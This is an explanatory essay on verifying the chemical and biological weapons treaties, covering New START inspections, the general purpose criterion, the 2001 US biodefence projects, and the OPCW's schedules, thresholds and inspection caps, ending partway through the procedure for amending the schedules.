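# Lessons from the chemical and biological weapons treaties for verifying capabilities that cannot be counted

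## What does it mean to verify a capability that cannot be counted?

Two treaties ban whole classes of weapon that a state can make with ordinary industrial and medical means. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins as weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, does the same for poisons. In arms control, verification means collecting evidence about whether a state keeps a treaty and judging compliance from that evidence. This is hard for both treaties. An inspector can find and count missiles, but the ability to make a nerve agent or a pathogen is a mixture of equipment, materials and skill that has no unit to count, and most of it also has innocent uses.

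The CWC has an inspectorate and the BWC has none, so the two treaties allow a rough comparison, which people who want rules for artificial intelligence have begun to study. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) liken autonomous weapons to biological agents because developers can build both with civilian equipment, and a model made for logistics can later select targets. They also looked at who checks compliance in 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021, and found that nearly 40% provide for no oversight.

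### Counting warheads

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows how verification works when a treaty limits objects. It was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

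The two governments exchanged lists stating how many warheads sat on each missile. Up to ten times a year, each side could send a team at short notice to one of the other's bases to pick a missile and count its reentry vehicles (the cones that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere). The host could cover the reentry vehicles as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors then compared their count with the number on the list. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate that inspections would expose "discrepancies between what is reported and what is actually happening", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

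Much of the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* is meant to prevent cheating in that comparison. Every missile bears a unique identifier. Within an hour of learning which base the team has chosen, the host must stop moving missiles out and may not start work on adding or removing reentry vehicles. If the host says that an object on a missile is non-nuclear, the claim is tested with a neutron detector. The host's escorts first measure the background radiation while the inspectors watch, then set a threshold at the average background count plus four times its square root. With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Such counts vary randomly around their average by roughly its square root, so a harmless object would almost never exceed the threshold by chance. The treaty treats an object at or below the threshold as non-nuclear. A reading above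 it must be recorded in the inspection report, which leaves the two governments to argue about what the reading means.

Even nuclear warhead counts depended on some convenient choices. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because both countries keep bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would find none on the aircraft. START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced, counted launchers and assigned a number of warheads to each. The launchers were a measurable proxy for warheads, which nobody could count directly. New START also did not follow a warhead once it came off its launcher, so the parties left warheads in bunkers uncounted and limited only the part of their nuclear forces that they could check.

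### Stockpiles, and the ability to replace them

The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. It works from declarations, which are states' formal reports of the sites, materials or activities that the treaty covers. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) explains that a National Authority in each member state submits these declarations.

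Much of the OPCW's work was counting, as under New START. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, and fourteen declared 97 production plants, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stock in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, Chemistry World reported. Inspectors can count tonnes of agent and artillery shells as they count warheads, because the state lists them, the inspectors find them, and they no longer exist after destruction.

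The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted both to destroy existing stocks and to prevent "re-emergence", the return of chemical weapons after their destruction. John Walker, who worked on the treaty for the British foreign ministry from 1985 to 2020, gives the two aims equal weight. Walker (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that preventing re-emergence is difficult because the basic ingredients stay in the civil chemical industry even after the weapons are destroyed. Nobody can measure a state's remaining ability to make a weapon in tonnes and track it to zero.

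The owners of the 97 old chemical weapons production plants destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful production. Inspectors can count a demolished plant as gone, but a converted plant still stands, with a different purpose. The CWC gives inspectors extensive rights of access for ten years after a conversion and leaves the members to decide what happens then. Walker recounts that Russia objected to any further checks, others wanted modest ones, and in 2012 they settled on at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring. That looks more like a bargain than a measurement, since there is no test for when a factory stops being a possible weapons factory.

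This problem is called dual use, because the same thing has both peaceful and military uses. Standfield gives the examples of pesticides and ballpoint pen ink, whose ingredients can also be used in chemical weapons. A ban on everything with a military use would shut down much of the chemical industry. Both treaties therefore ban an agent unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. An inspector can identify and weigh a chemical but has to infer why the state holds it.

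An inspector at a working chemical plant therefore also measures a proxy, and a looser one than the launchers of START I, which at least had a maximum load. A plant that produces a risky chemical in bulk may supply only pesticide makers, and a plant that handles nothing of interest this year may have the equipment and staff to do so next year.

### Why quantity means less in biology

The BWC, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It now has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*. The treaty has little institutional support beyond that unit, which is part of the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, supports meetings and handles the members'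 yearly exchange of information. In 2022 the members agreed to enlarge the unit from three staff to four. An introductory booklet, *Biological Weapons Convention*, gives the treaty's annual budget as just over 2.1 million US dollars. A member that suspects a violation can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the treaty has no inspectorate, and a protocol that would have added verification failed in 2001.

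With chemicals, quantity keeps some meaning. The declared stocks ran to tens of thousands of tonnes, and a stock of that size needs plants, stores and transport, all of which leave traces. Living agents multiply. A state can keep a small culture and grow a large one from it when it chooses, so an inspector who records what is in the freezer today learns little about what the state could have later. The same fact weakens disarmament. Destroying a large stock of a pathogen achieves much less than destroying a large stock of nerve agent if a small sample survives, along with the people who know how to work with it. (Toxins, which the BWC also covers, do not multiply, though the organisms that produce them do.)

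Finding a small sample of a dangerous organism would prove little, since hospitals, vaccine makers and defensive research programmes have reasons to keep them. The BWC Implementation Support Unit describes biological weapons as "relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal" compared with other weapons of mass destruction. A numerical limit like those in New START, set in grams per country, would be almost meaningless because a state could comply until it decided to exceed it.

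### Correct declarations and complete ones

Suppose a state truthfully describes four chemical plants in its declaration but omits a fifth that it owns. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and inspectors will find nothing wrong at the four declared plants.

Inspectors test whether a declaration is correct by going to the places it lists and comparing what they find with it. To test whether it is complete, they have to search places the state has not declared, and finding nothing may only mean that they searched in the wrong place. New START handled this problem well, mostly because missiles are large and come from few factories. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its plant at Votkinsk, and each missile carried its identifier from then on. The United States also used satellites to look for missiles that did not fit the records, so Russia would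 have needed a hidden factory to build a hidden missile force.

The chemical industry has no equivalent of Votkinsk, the Soviet missile plant where American inspectors monitored what left the factory. Potentially relevant plants exist wherever there is a chemical industry, and Walker's account is that covering them all was neither practically nor politically possible. The negotiators therefore combined declarations and regular visits for the most relevant plants with challenge inspections, which a member can request at any site, declared or not. Challenge inspections are the CWC's main formal tool for checking that declarations are complete, but they work only if somebody already suspects something.

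Reports on the CWC's success usually contain the word "declared", which is an important qualification. After July 2023 the OPCW could confirm that all declared stockpiles were gone. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that in August 2026 Syria, working with the OPCW's staff, destroyed another 42 munitions from the programme of its former ruler, Bashar al-Assad, and that more remnants await destruction. Those munitions cannot have belonged to the stock that the OPCW had counted down to zero three years earlier. The 2023 count was correct, but it covered only what states had declared.

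### What one alarm is worth

Even if the list of sites is complete and inspectors can visit every one, dual use means that an inspection for purpose will sometimes flag an innocent site. The following numbers are invented, and the error rates of real inspections are not known, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are violators. An inspection catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant sites. Most people would call that a good inspection.

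| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant sites | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All sites | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The inspectors raise about 59 alarms, and 9 of them are real, so the chance that a flagged site is a violator is 9 / 58.5, or about 15%. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a violation at that site from 1% to 15%. Most alarms are false because compliant sites outnumber violators by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among compliant sites produces more alarms than the violators do. A government that treated each alarm as proof would wrongly accuse about 50 plants, catch 9 violators, and miss one.

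Requiring stronger signs before flagging a site makes each alarm more reliable, but inspectors then miss more violators. Suppose the stricter standard lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%. Inspectors now raise about 16 alarms, of which 6 are real. The chance that an alarm is real rises to 38%, but four of the ten violators go undetected.

Inspecting the flagged sites a second time seems better. If the second inspection has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, about 8 violators and 2 or 3 compliant sites are flagged again, and the chance that a twice-flagged site is a violator rises to 77%. In a dual-use plant, however, the errors will often not be independent. If the inspectors flagged a pesticide factory because its equipment would also suit a weapons programme, the same equipment will trigger the same alarm on the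 second visit, so repeating the inspection adds almost nothing. The inspectors need evidence that can go wrong in a different way, such as purchase records, samples or interviews with staff.

The neutron test in New START can avoid nearly all false alarms because the background level is known from physics and the drafters could set the threshold far above it. No one knows the equivalent background for a fermenter or a chemical reactor, that is, how suspicious a legitimate one normally looks.

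Prior suspicion can do more than a better inspection to raise the odds that an alarm is right. Suppose intelligence narrows the search to 20 sites, including all 10 violators. The same inspection, which detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, then raises an average of 9 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, so an alarm is right about 95% of the time. This favors sending inspectors to sites that are already under suspicion. But the result then depends on whoever drew up the list, usually one government's intelligence service, and other members may be unable to see its evidence and unwilling to trust it.

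## How do the treaties ban a weapon by its purpose?

To judge why a state holds a germ or a chemical, an inspector needs a rule about purposes, and the wording of that rule has caused most of the disputes. Article I of the BWC, in the text published by the US State Department, bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as vaccines do.) A separate clause bans weapons, equipment and delivery devices "designed" to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

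The clause on agents contains the general purpose criterion. A state can break this clause by holding a type of agent that has no peaceful use, or by holding more of an agent that does have one than its peaceful work could justify. The clause doesn't list specific agents or set quantity limits. The clause on weapons has no exception for peaceful purposes, and American officials later argued over whether that ruled out building a model bomb for defensive research.

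Article II of the CWC, in the text on the OPCW website, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. All such chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a state with a genuine permitted purpose still breaks the rule if it holds far more than that purpose requires.

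The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control"

Munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm with these chemicals also count as chemical weapons, even without the chemicals. For example, an empty shell built for nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

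### Chlorine, a medicine and an agent nobody has invented

Chlorine meets the definition of a toxic chemical, but waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A city may need tonnes of it, so neither the type of chemical nor the quantity in storage would reveal a violation. It becomes a chemical weapon when an army intends to release it on people. Because chlorine has legitimate uses, the rule did little to restrict Syria's access to it after the country joined the CWC in 2013. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) cites a count of 311 chemical attacks in Syria after it joined. The attacks killed 517 people, and most of them used chlorine.

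Quantity is better evidence when a toxin is used as a medicine. Doctors inject botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms. Both treaties cover it, since the BWC applies to toxins and the CWC to toxic chemicals, whatever their origin. A clinic's tiny doses are plainly medical, but a kilogram in an army depot would be very hard to explain as medicine.

The criterion also covers agents that nobody has yet invented. If a chemist discovers a new poison next year and a state makes it for use in war, the CWC already bans it without an amendment. The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, are close to a real example. Attackers used one in England in 2018, and that use was illegal even though members added Novichoks to the treaty's schedules, its lists for declaration and inspection, only in 2019. The BWC applies in the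 same way to new organisms, including any designed with artificial intelligence.

The drawback of this flexibility is that no instrument can detect purpose, and the owner's plans may change while the stock stays the same. Governments can also disagree about what the broad wording covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and in the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the BWC does not cover insects.

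### Three secret American projects

The best-known test of the criterion involved the United States, which had campaigned for the BWC. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects that the US government described as biodefence (research into protection against biological attack).

In Clear Vision, a project that began in 1997, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs. The agency had heard that at least one country was trying to buy such bomblets, and it had tried and failed to get one itself. Battelle, a military contractor in Ohio, tested how the copy released harmless bacteria. Intelligence officials said the copy lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

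The Pentagon's Project Bacchus built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* reports that the factory made about two pounds of harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997. Russia's vaccine had failed to protect hamsters against the strain, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the American vaccine would also fail. Enemark writes as if the project had already produced the strain, but Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke denied this on the day the story appeared in the press.

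The U.S. government argued that all three projects were legal because their purpose was protective. Clarke said at the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that the BWC permits purely defensive work and "small quantities of a known agent" for study. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House had reached the same conclusion about the bomblet. The federal statute on biological weapons gave them some support, because it exempts even delivery systems if their purpose is protective or otherwise peaceful.

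Clarke's point about small quantities is weaker than it sounds, because Article I makes no allowance for them. It would ban a gram of anthrax that had no peaceful justification and allow a much larger stock that had one. The real question for Project Jefferson was whether a vaccine-resistant strain could be a justified type of agent. Enemark thinks the fairer reading is that it could, since the aim was to prepare for a known threat. In 1989 the commander of the US Army's biodefence institute had taken a stricter view, telling the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

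Clear Vision was harder to defend. A State Department official argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it, and another official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." Enemark agrees, because the clause on weapons uses the word "designed" rather than "intended". He compares this to a rifle that someone uses to stir paint, which is still designed to fire bullets. Critics also made a practical argument for this reading, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*. If defensive intent could excuse a bomb, a state could build every component of a biological weapon in the name of defence, and nobody could judge whether it was complying.

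The ban covers equipment designed "for hostile purposes", so the CIA's lawyers could reply that the agency's engineers designed their device, which had no fuse, to measure how a mist spreads. But the engineers copied it from a weapon, and the copy was useful only because it behaved like one. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators of the BWC, seemed to support both sides. Enemark cites him as saying that the treaty was never meant to legitimise delivery devices for defence, while Miller and colleagues report that he called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal".

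Leonard complained mainly about secrecy, and the critics had a stronger case on this point. The United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that BWC members exchange. Even the White House did not know their full extent, because the Pentagon had not told it about the Nevada factory. Tucker argues that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret.

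Foreign governments said little in public, but one European official told Brugger (*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*) that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. No international body ever ruled on whether the projects were legal.

### What may the police use?

Law enforcement is the most disputed purpose that the CWC permits. The treaty defines a riot control agent, such as tear gas, as a chemical outside the schedules that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but members promise not to use them "as a method of warfare", according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry. A government can therefore lawfully use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers. Russia is accused of breaking this rule in Ukraine.

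The treaty is less clear about whether the police may use anything stronger. Its phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control" suggests that riot control is only one part of law enforcement, but the text does not describe the rest. According to a conference report by CBW Events, the CWC's ambiguous terms are "not there by accident". In a 2018 statement quoted in Dando (2020), the International Committee of the Red Cross takes the narrow view that police should have only riot control agents.

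Russia had already acted on a broader view. In October 2002, armed Chechen separatists held about 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces filled the building with an undisclosed chemical agent, believed to contain relatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl, then stormed it and shot the hostage-takers. The agent killed more than 120 hostages (Crowley and Dando, 2024, *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*). Rescuing hostages is law enforcement by any ordinary meaning, so an objection under the CWC had to rest on the chemical and how Russia used it.

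The members eventually took that route on 1 December 2021, when they voted 85 to 10 that the use of aerosols (fine airborne droplets or particles) of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) explains that the margin between a dose that sedates and one that kills can be very small in an aerosol, because the chemical spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast. Nobody can adjust the dose for each person in a full theatre the way an anaesthetist can for one patient. The decision does not affect other permitted purposes, so hospitals may still use fentanyl.

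This reasoning makes the criterion easier to apply. Once the members have agreed that a type of chemical, delivered in a certain way, cannot fit the purpose the police claim, nobody has to decide what the police intended. An investigator can look for an aerosol device and a sample of the chemical instead.

But the decision is narrow. Crowley and Dando point out that it does not define what counts as a chemical that acts on the central nervous system, and that it leaves out gases, dart guns and chemicals that attack other parts of the body. Russia's envoy also complained to TASS that the decision does not specify which of these chemicals it bans, saying that about 10,000 exist, with uses in farming and medicine. Russia, China, Iran and Syria declared that the members had exceeded their powers and that the decision had no legal effect. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained on a point of procedure.

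### Scoring laboratories in place of proving intent

A recent proposal would make the BWC's criterion easier to apply without changing it. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in November 2025, argue that the treaty should keep its definition because it adapts so well to new technology. Since hostile intent is nearly impossible to prove, they would have auditors score laboratories and production sites on four indicators:

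- **Technical risk:** whether the site holds or makes dangerous agents without justification, or lacks suitable containment.
- **Executive oversight:** whether leaders, safety committees and senior scientists supervise the work.
- **Negligence:** whether the site neglects records, safety plans, reviews of dual-use research or staff vetting.
- **Transparency:** whether it refuses audits and peer review or hides its methods and aims.

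Each indicator gets a score from Tier 1, the best, to Tier 4, and auditors can average the four scores. An overall score of Tier 4 is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, and could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope that governments will accept a graded score more readily than a verdict of guilty or innocent. They concede that members would argue over the thresholds, that the BWC has no trained auditors, and that mixing safety with security can make it harder to tell an accident from a violation.

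The 2001 case is a useful test of the idea. The scores below for Clear Vision are invented but based on what became public.

| Indicator | What became public | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Harmless bacteria in the tests | 1 |
| Executive oversight | Legal reviews, but the White House learned of the project late | 2 |
| Negligence | No reported lapses in safety or vetting | 1 |
| Transparency | Secret, and absent from the annual declarations | 4 |

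The average is 2, which in the framework means research that is probably peaceful but has uneven safeguards. That may well describe Clear Vision fairly, but averaging could give a real weapons programme a score almost as low. A secret laboratory with unjustified agents would score 4 for technical risk and 4 for transparency, but with good safety records and diligent committees it could score 1 on the other two indicators. Its average would then be 2.5, well short of Tier 4.

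Auditors could use the worst score instead of the average. The weapons laboratory would then fall into Tier 4, but so would Clear Vision and any defensive laboratory that kept its work equally secret. The auditors would also first have to know that Clear Vision existed, and most of the US government did not.

The framework would have given the US government a reason to disclose more, as Leonard wanted. It could not have settled the legal argument over the bomblet, because officials on both sides knew what the CIA had built but disagreed about what "designed" means. The BWC's members would have to settle that by agreeing on an interpretation, as the CWC's members tried to do for aerosols.

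## How does the chemical weapons treaty decide what to declare and inspect?

The general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, so it is little help to an inspector choosing among thousands of factories. The CWC relies on lists and quantities for that choice. An annex lists chemicals in three Schedules, and a government must declare any site that handles more than a certain amount of a listed chemical. It must also declare sites that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

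The Schedules determine only what states report and where inspectors routinely go. According to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An army that stored botulinum toxin for use in war would be breaking the treaty, even though the toxin is on no Schedule. Laboratories may lawfully use tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a natural poison on the strictest Schedule, in medical tests.

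### Three lists and a class for everything else

Schedule 1 lists the chemicals most closely linked to weapons and with the fewest peaceful uses, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. The drafters told members deciding what to list to consider whether anyone had made or used a chemical as a weapon, whether it closely resembles one already listed, and whether it has any real civilian use. Hardly any business needs these chemicals, so the treaty can come close to banning them. A member may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

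The treaty also limits equipment. A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the vessels together may not exceed 500 litres (vessels of 5 litres or less do not count). The production line may not run continuously. Inspectors can check these limits by examining the equipment, without having to judge anyone's intentions. The treaty allows some smaller producers outside that facility, up to 10 kg a year each, and laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to report.

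Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. It includes the hallucinogen BZ and many precursors, which are ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Both the companies that make these chemicals and those that process or consume them must report, since a buyer could divert them. Each plant must state what it uses the chemical for, where it sends the product, how much it could produce, and whether its equipment serves one purpose or several.

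Some former weapons are now basic industrial materials and are listed in Schedule 3. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, for example, were among the earliest military poison gases, and Perry Robinson's *The CWC Verification Regime* (1998) describes them as widely and heavily used in industry to make other products. Only producers have to declare their sites, and they report their output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*). Governments also declare national totals for production, imports and exports. Tracking every customer would bring a large part of the chemical industry into the system.

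The remaining class has no list of chemicals because it concerns equipment. The UK government (2016) tells companies that plants making unlisted organic chemicals matter because of their "versatile production capabilities". The treaty sets a lower declaration threshold for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many known chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as fuels, do not have to report.

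Chlorine falls into none of these classes. It is on no Schedule, and because it contains no carbon, a chlorine plant does not count as a producer of organic chemicals. Most of the chemical attacks in Syria after 2013 therefore used a substance that the declaration system was not designed to track. Listing chlorine on Schedule 3 would have required governments to declare large producers and national totals, but not sites that only use chlorine, so the declarations would have revealed little about how buyers meant to use it.

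### The thresholds

The Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's inspection rules, sets two threshold amounts for most classes of chemicals. A government must declare any site that exceeds the lower threshold, and inspectors can routinely visit any site that exceeds the higher one.

| Class | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year, or any amount made for protection | Every declared facility | Production |
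| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, total for the site | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production |
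| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, one chemical at one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Production |

A site that processes 5 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor each year appears in its government's declaration but gets no routine inspection. A site meets a Schedule 2 threshold if it exceeded that amount in any of the previous three years or expects to in the coming year, so a company cannot avoid declaration by pausing for a year. For unlisted chemicals, only the previous year matters.

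Governments have had to interpret these amounts, even though they look exact. The treaty generally exempts mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, but leaves the members to decide what "low" means. Perry Robinson found in 1998 that they had not agreed on this, or on which products of biotechnology count as organic chemicals produced "by synthesis". Each National Authority decided for itself, so one government could declare a plant that another would have left out. The members have since settled some of these questions. A chart from India's National Authority (NACWC) gives 30% as the low-concentration limit for Schedule 3, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) gives governments instructions for reporting.

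### Which sites get a visit

Inspectors visit Schedule 1 facilities systematically and may also install monitoring instruments there. The risk at each facility determines how often they come.

A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial inspection, normally within a year of its first declaration. Inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, how much it could produce, and how easily it could switch to making, storing and filling toxic chemicals. Their assessment determines how often they return, up to twice a year. The treaty doesn't limit how many of these visits a country can receive.

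For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the OPCW selects sites to inspect at random, and the treaty suggests using specially designed software to do so. The selection is weighted to spread inspections fairly around the world and to take account of what the OPCW knows about each site. For unlisted chemicals, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* lists proposals from member states as a third factor. No site may receive more than two of these inspections a year.

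Each country also has a yearly cap on inspections of Schedule 3 sites and unlisted-chemical sites combined. The cap is three inspections plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 60 such sites can receive at most 3 + 3 = 6 inspections. For a country with 1,000 sites, the formula gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the limit of 20 applies.

| Declared sites in the two classes | Most inspections a year | Share of sites | Average wait for one site |
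|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 60 | 6 | 10% | 10 years |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |

The two limits meet at 340 sites, because 3 plus 5 percent of 340 is 20. Below that number, every 20 additional sites allow one more inspection. Once a country has 340 sites, adding more doesn't increase the number of inspections allowed, so each new site slightly lowers the chance that inspectors will visit any of the others. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore get the fewest inspections per site.

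Nearly nine in ten declared facilities in India's large chemical industry are in the unlisted class. The most recent year in the NACWC's undated chart has 1 declared facility for Schedule 1, 41 for Schedule 2, 39 for Schedule 3 and 574 for unlisted chemicals. If each Schedule 3 and unlisted facility counts as one site open to inspection, the cap covers 613 sites and allows 20 inspections a year, or an average of one visit per site about every 31 years.

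A government or company that wanted to cheat would care about the chance of inspection over the life of its programme. If every site has the same chance in the lottery and the OPCW uses its whole allowance, a site has a 65% chance of at least one visit in ten years in the country with 60 sites, and an 18% chance in the country with 1,000. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because inspectors may visit and still find nothing.

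### Do inspectors neglect the most adaptable plants?

Critics object that this system concentrates inspections on the wrong factories. A Schedule 2 site may have used the same equipment to make the same commercial product for decades. A plant that makes small batches of many different organic chemicals can change products quickly, an ability a weapons programme would need, but it usually falls in the unlisted class, which is least likely to be inspected.

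The treaty's history gives the critics some support. Inspections of sites that produce unlisted chemicals were not due to start until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, once the OPCW had gained experience with the listed chemicals. Costanzi adds that inspectors spend time at textile plants that use flame retardants from the largest chemical family in the Schedules, although those flame retardants do not appear useful for making nerve agents. At the 2023 review conference, the United States proposed lighter rules for that family so that the OPCW could use the time elsewhere.

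Defenders of the system can answer that a weapons programme needs more than equipment. To make a known nerve agent in military quantities, an adaptable plant would also need precursors, many of which are on the Schedules. A plant that consumed more than a tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor would have to declare it, whatever else it made, and would then face the stricter rules. A government could omit the plant from its declaration, but the plant's suppliers and the countries that exported the chemical would still have records of the sale.

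Perry Robinson argues that there can be too much verification as well as too little, because members stay in the treaty only while they believe its benefits exceed its burdens. Hundreds of extra inspections a year at factories that make paint ingredients would cost money and make companies worry about their trade secrets, and most would only confirm that the factories make ordinary commercial products.

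The OPCW could answer much of the objection by weighting the lottery toward adaptable sites, without adding inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the sites in the country with 1,000 are highly adaptable. If the OPCW gives each of them ten times the weight of an ordinary site, they receive about 10.5 of the 20 inspections on average. An adaptable site's yearly chance of a visit rises from 2% to about 10.5%, and an ordinary site's falls to about 1%.

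The weighting works only if the OPCW knows which plants are adaptable. Suppose it recognises only 50 of the 100. The chance of a visit rises to nearly 14% for those 50 but falls to about 1.4% for the other 50, which is lower than in an unweighted lottery. A government that hid its adaptable plant among the ordinary ones would therefore benefit from the weighting.

The declarations make such mistakes likely. For a Schedule 2 plant, the government has to state whether the equipment is dedicated to one purpose or serves several. For an unlisted-chemical site, it gives the owner, the address, the main activities, the approximate number of plants and a broad range for total output. It does not have to name the chemicals or describe the equipment, even though versatile equipment is the reason this class of sites exists.

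The critics are therefore right about the gap, though more inspections would be an expensive way to close it. Adding the Schedule 2 question about multipurpose equipment to the form for unlisted-chemical sites would cost companies little and would better inform the random selection of sites to inspect. Small plants would still escape routine inspection. A plant that makes 100 tonnes a year of a phosphorus compound must be declared, but inspectors cannot routinely visit it unless the whole site makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals.

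National governments are supposed to cover what the OPCW does not. Under Article VI each member must take the "necessary measures" to ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, whether or not the chemicals are on a Schedule. Perry Robinson points out that the treaty specifies how to do this only for listed chemicals. For the far larger number of unlisted ones, each government decides what is necessary.

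Many governments have not finished the basic legislation. The OPCW (2026) reports that 131 of the 193 members say they have laws covering all the initial measures the treaty requires. Another 36 have laws covering some of them, and 26 have sent no information or said they have yet to pass a law. A national authority without legal powers cannot make a company report anything, so declarations from those countries may be incomplete.

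### How the Novichoks reached Schedule 1

The lists also become outdated, because negotiators based them on the weapons of the twentieth century and members must agree to add a chemical, which can take a long time. The Novichok nerve agents, for example, were still not on any Schedule in March 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

Changing the Schedules is easier than changing the treaty itself. An amendment to the articles fails if a single member votes against it, and every member that voted for it must then ratify it. For the lists, Article XV provides a quicker procedure:

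1. Any member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees the OPCW, recommends approval or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If anyone objects, the Conference of all the members decides at its next session.
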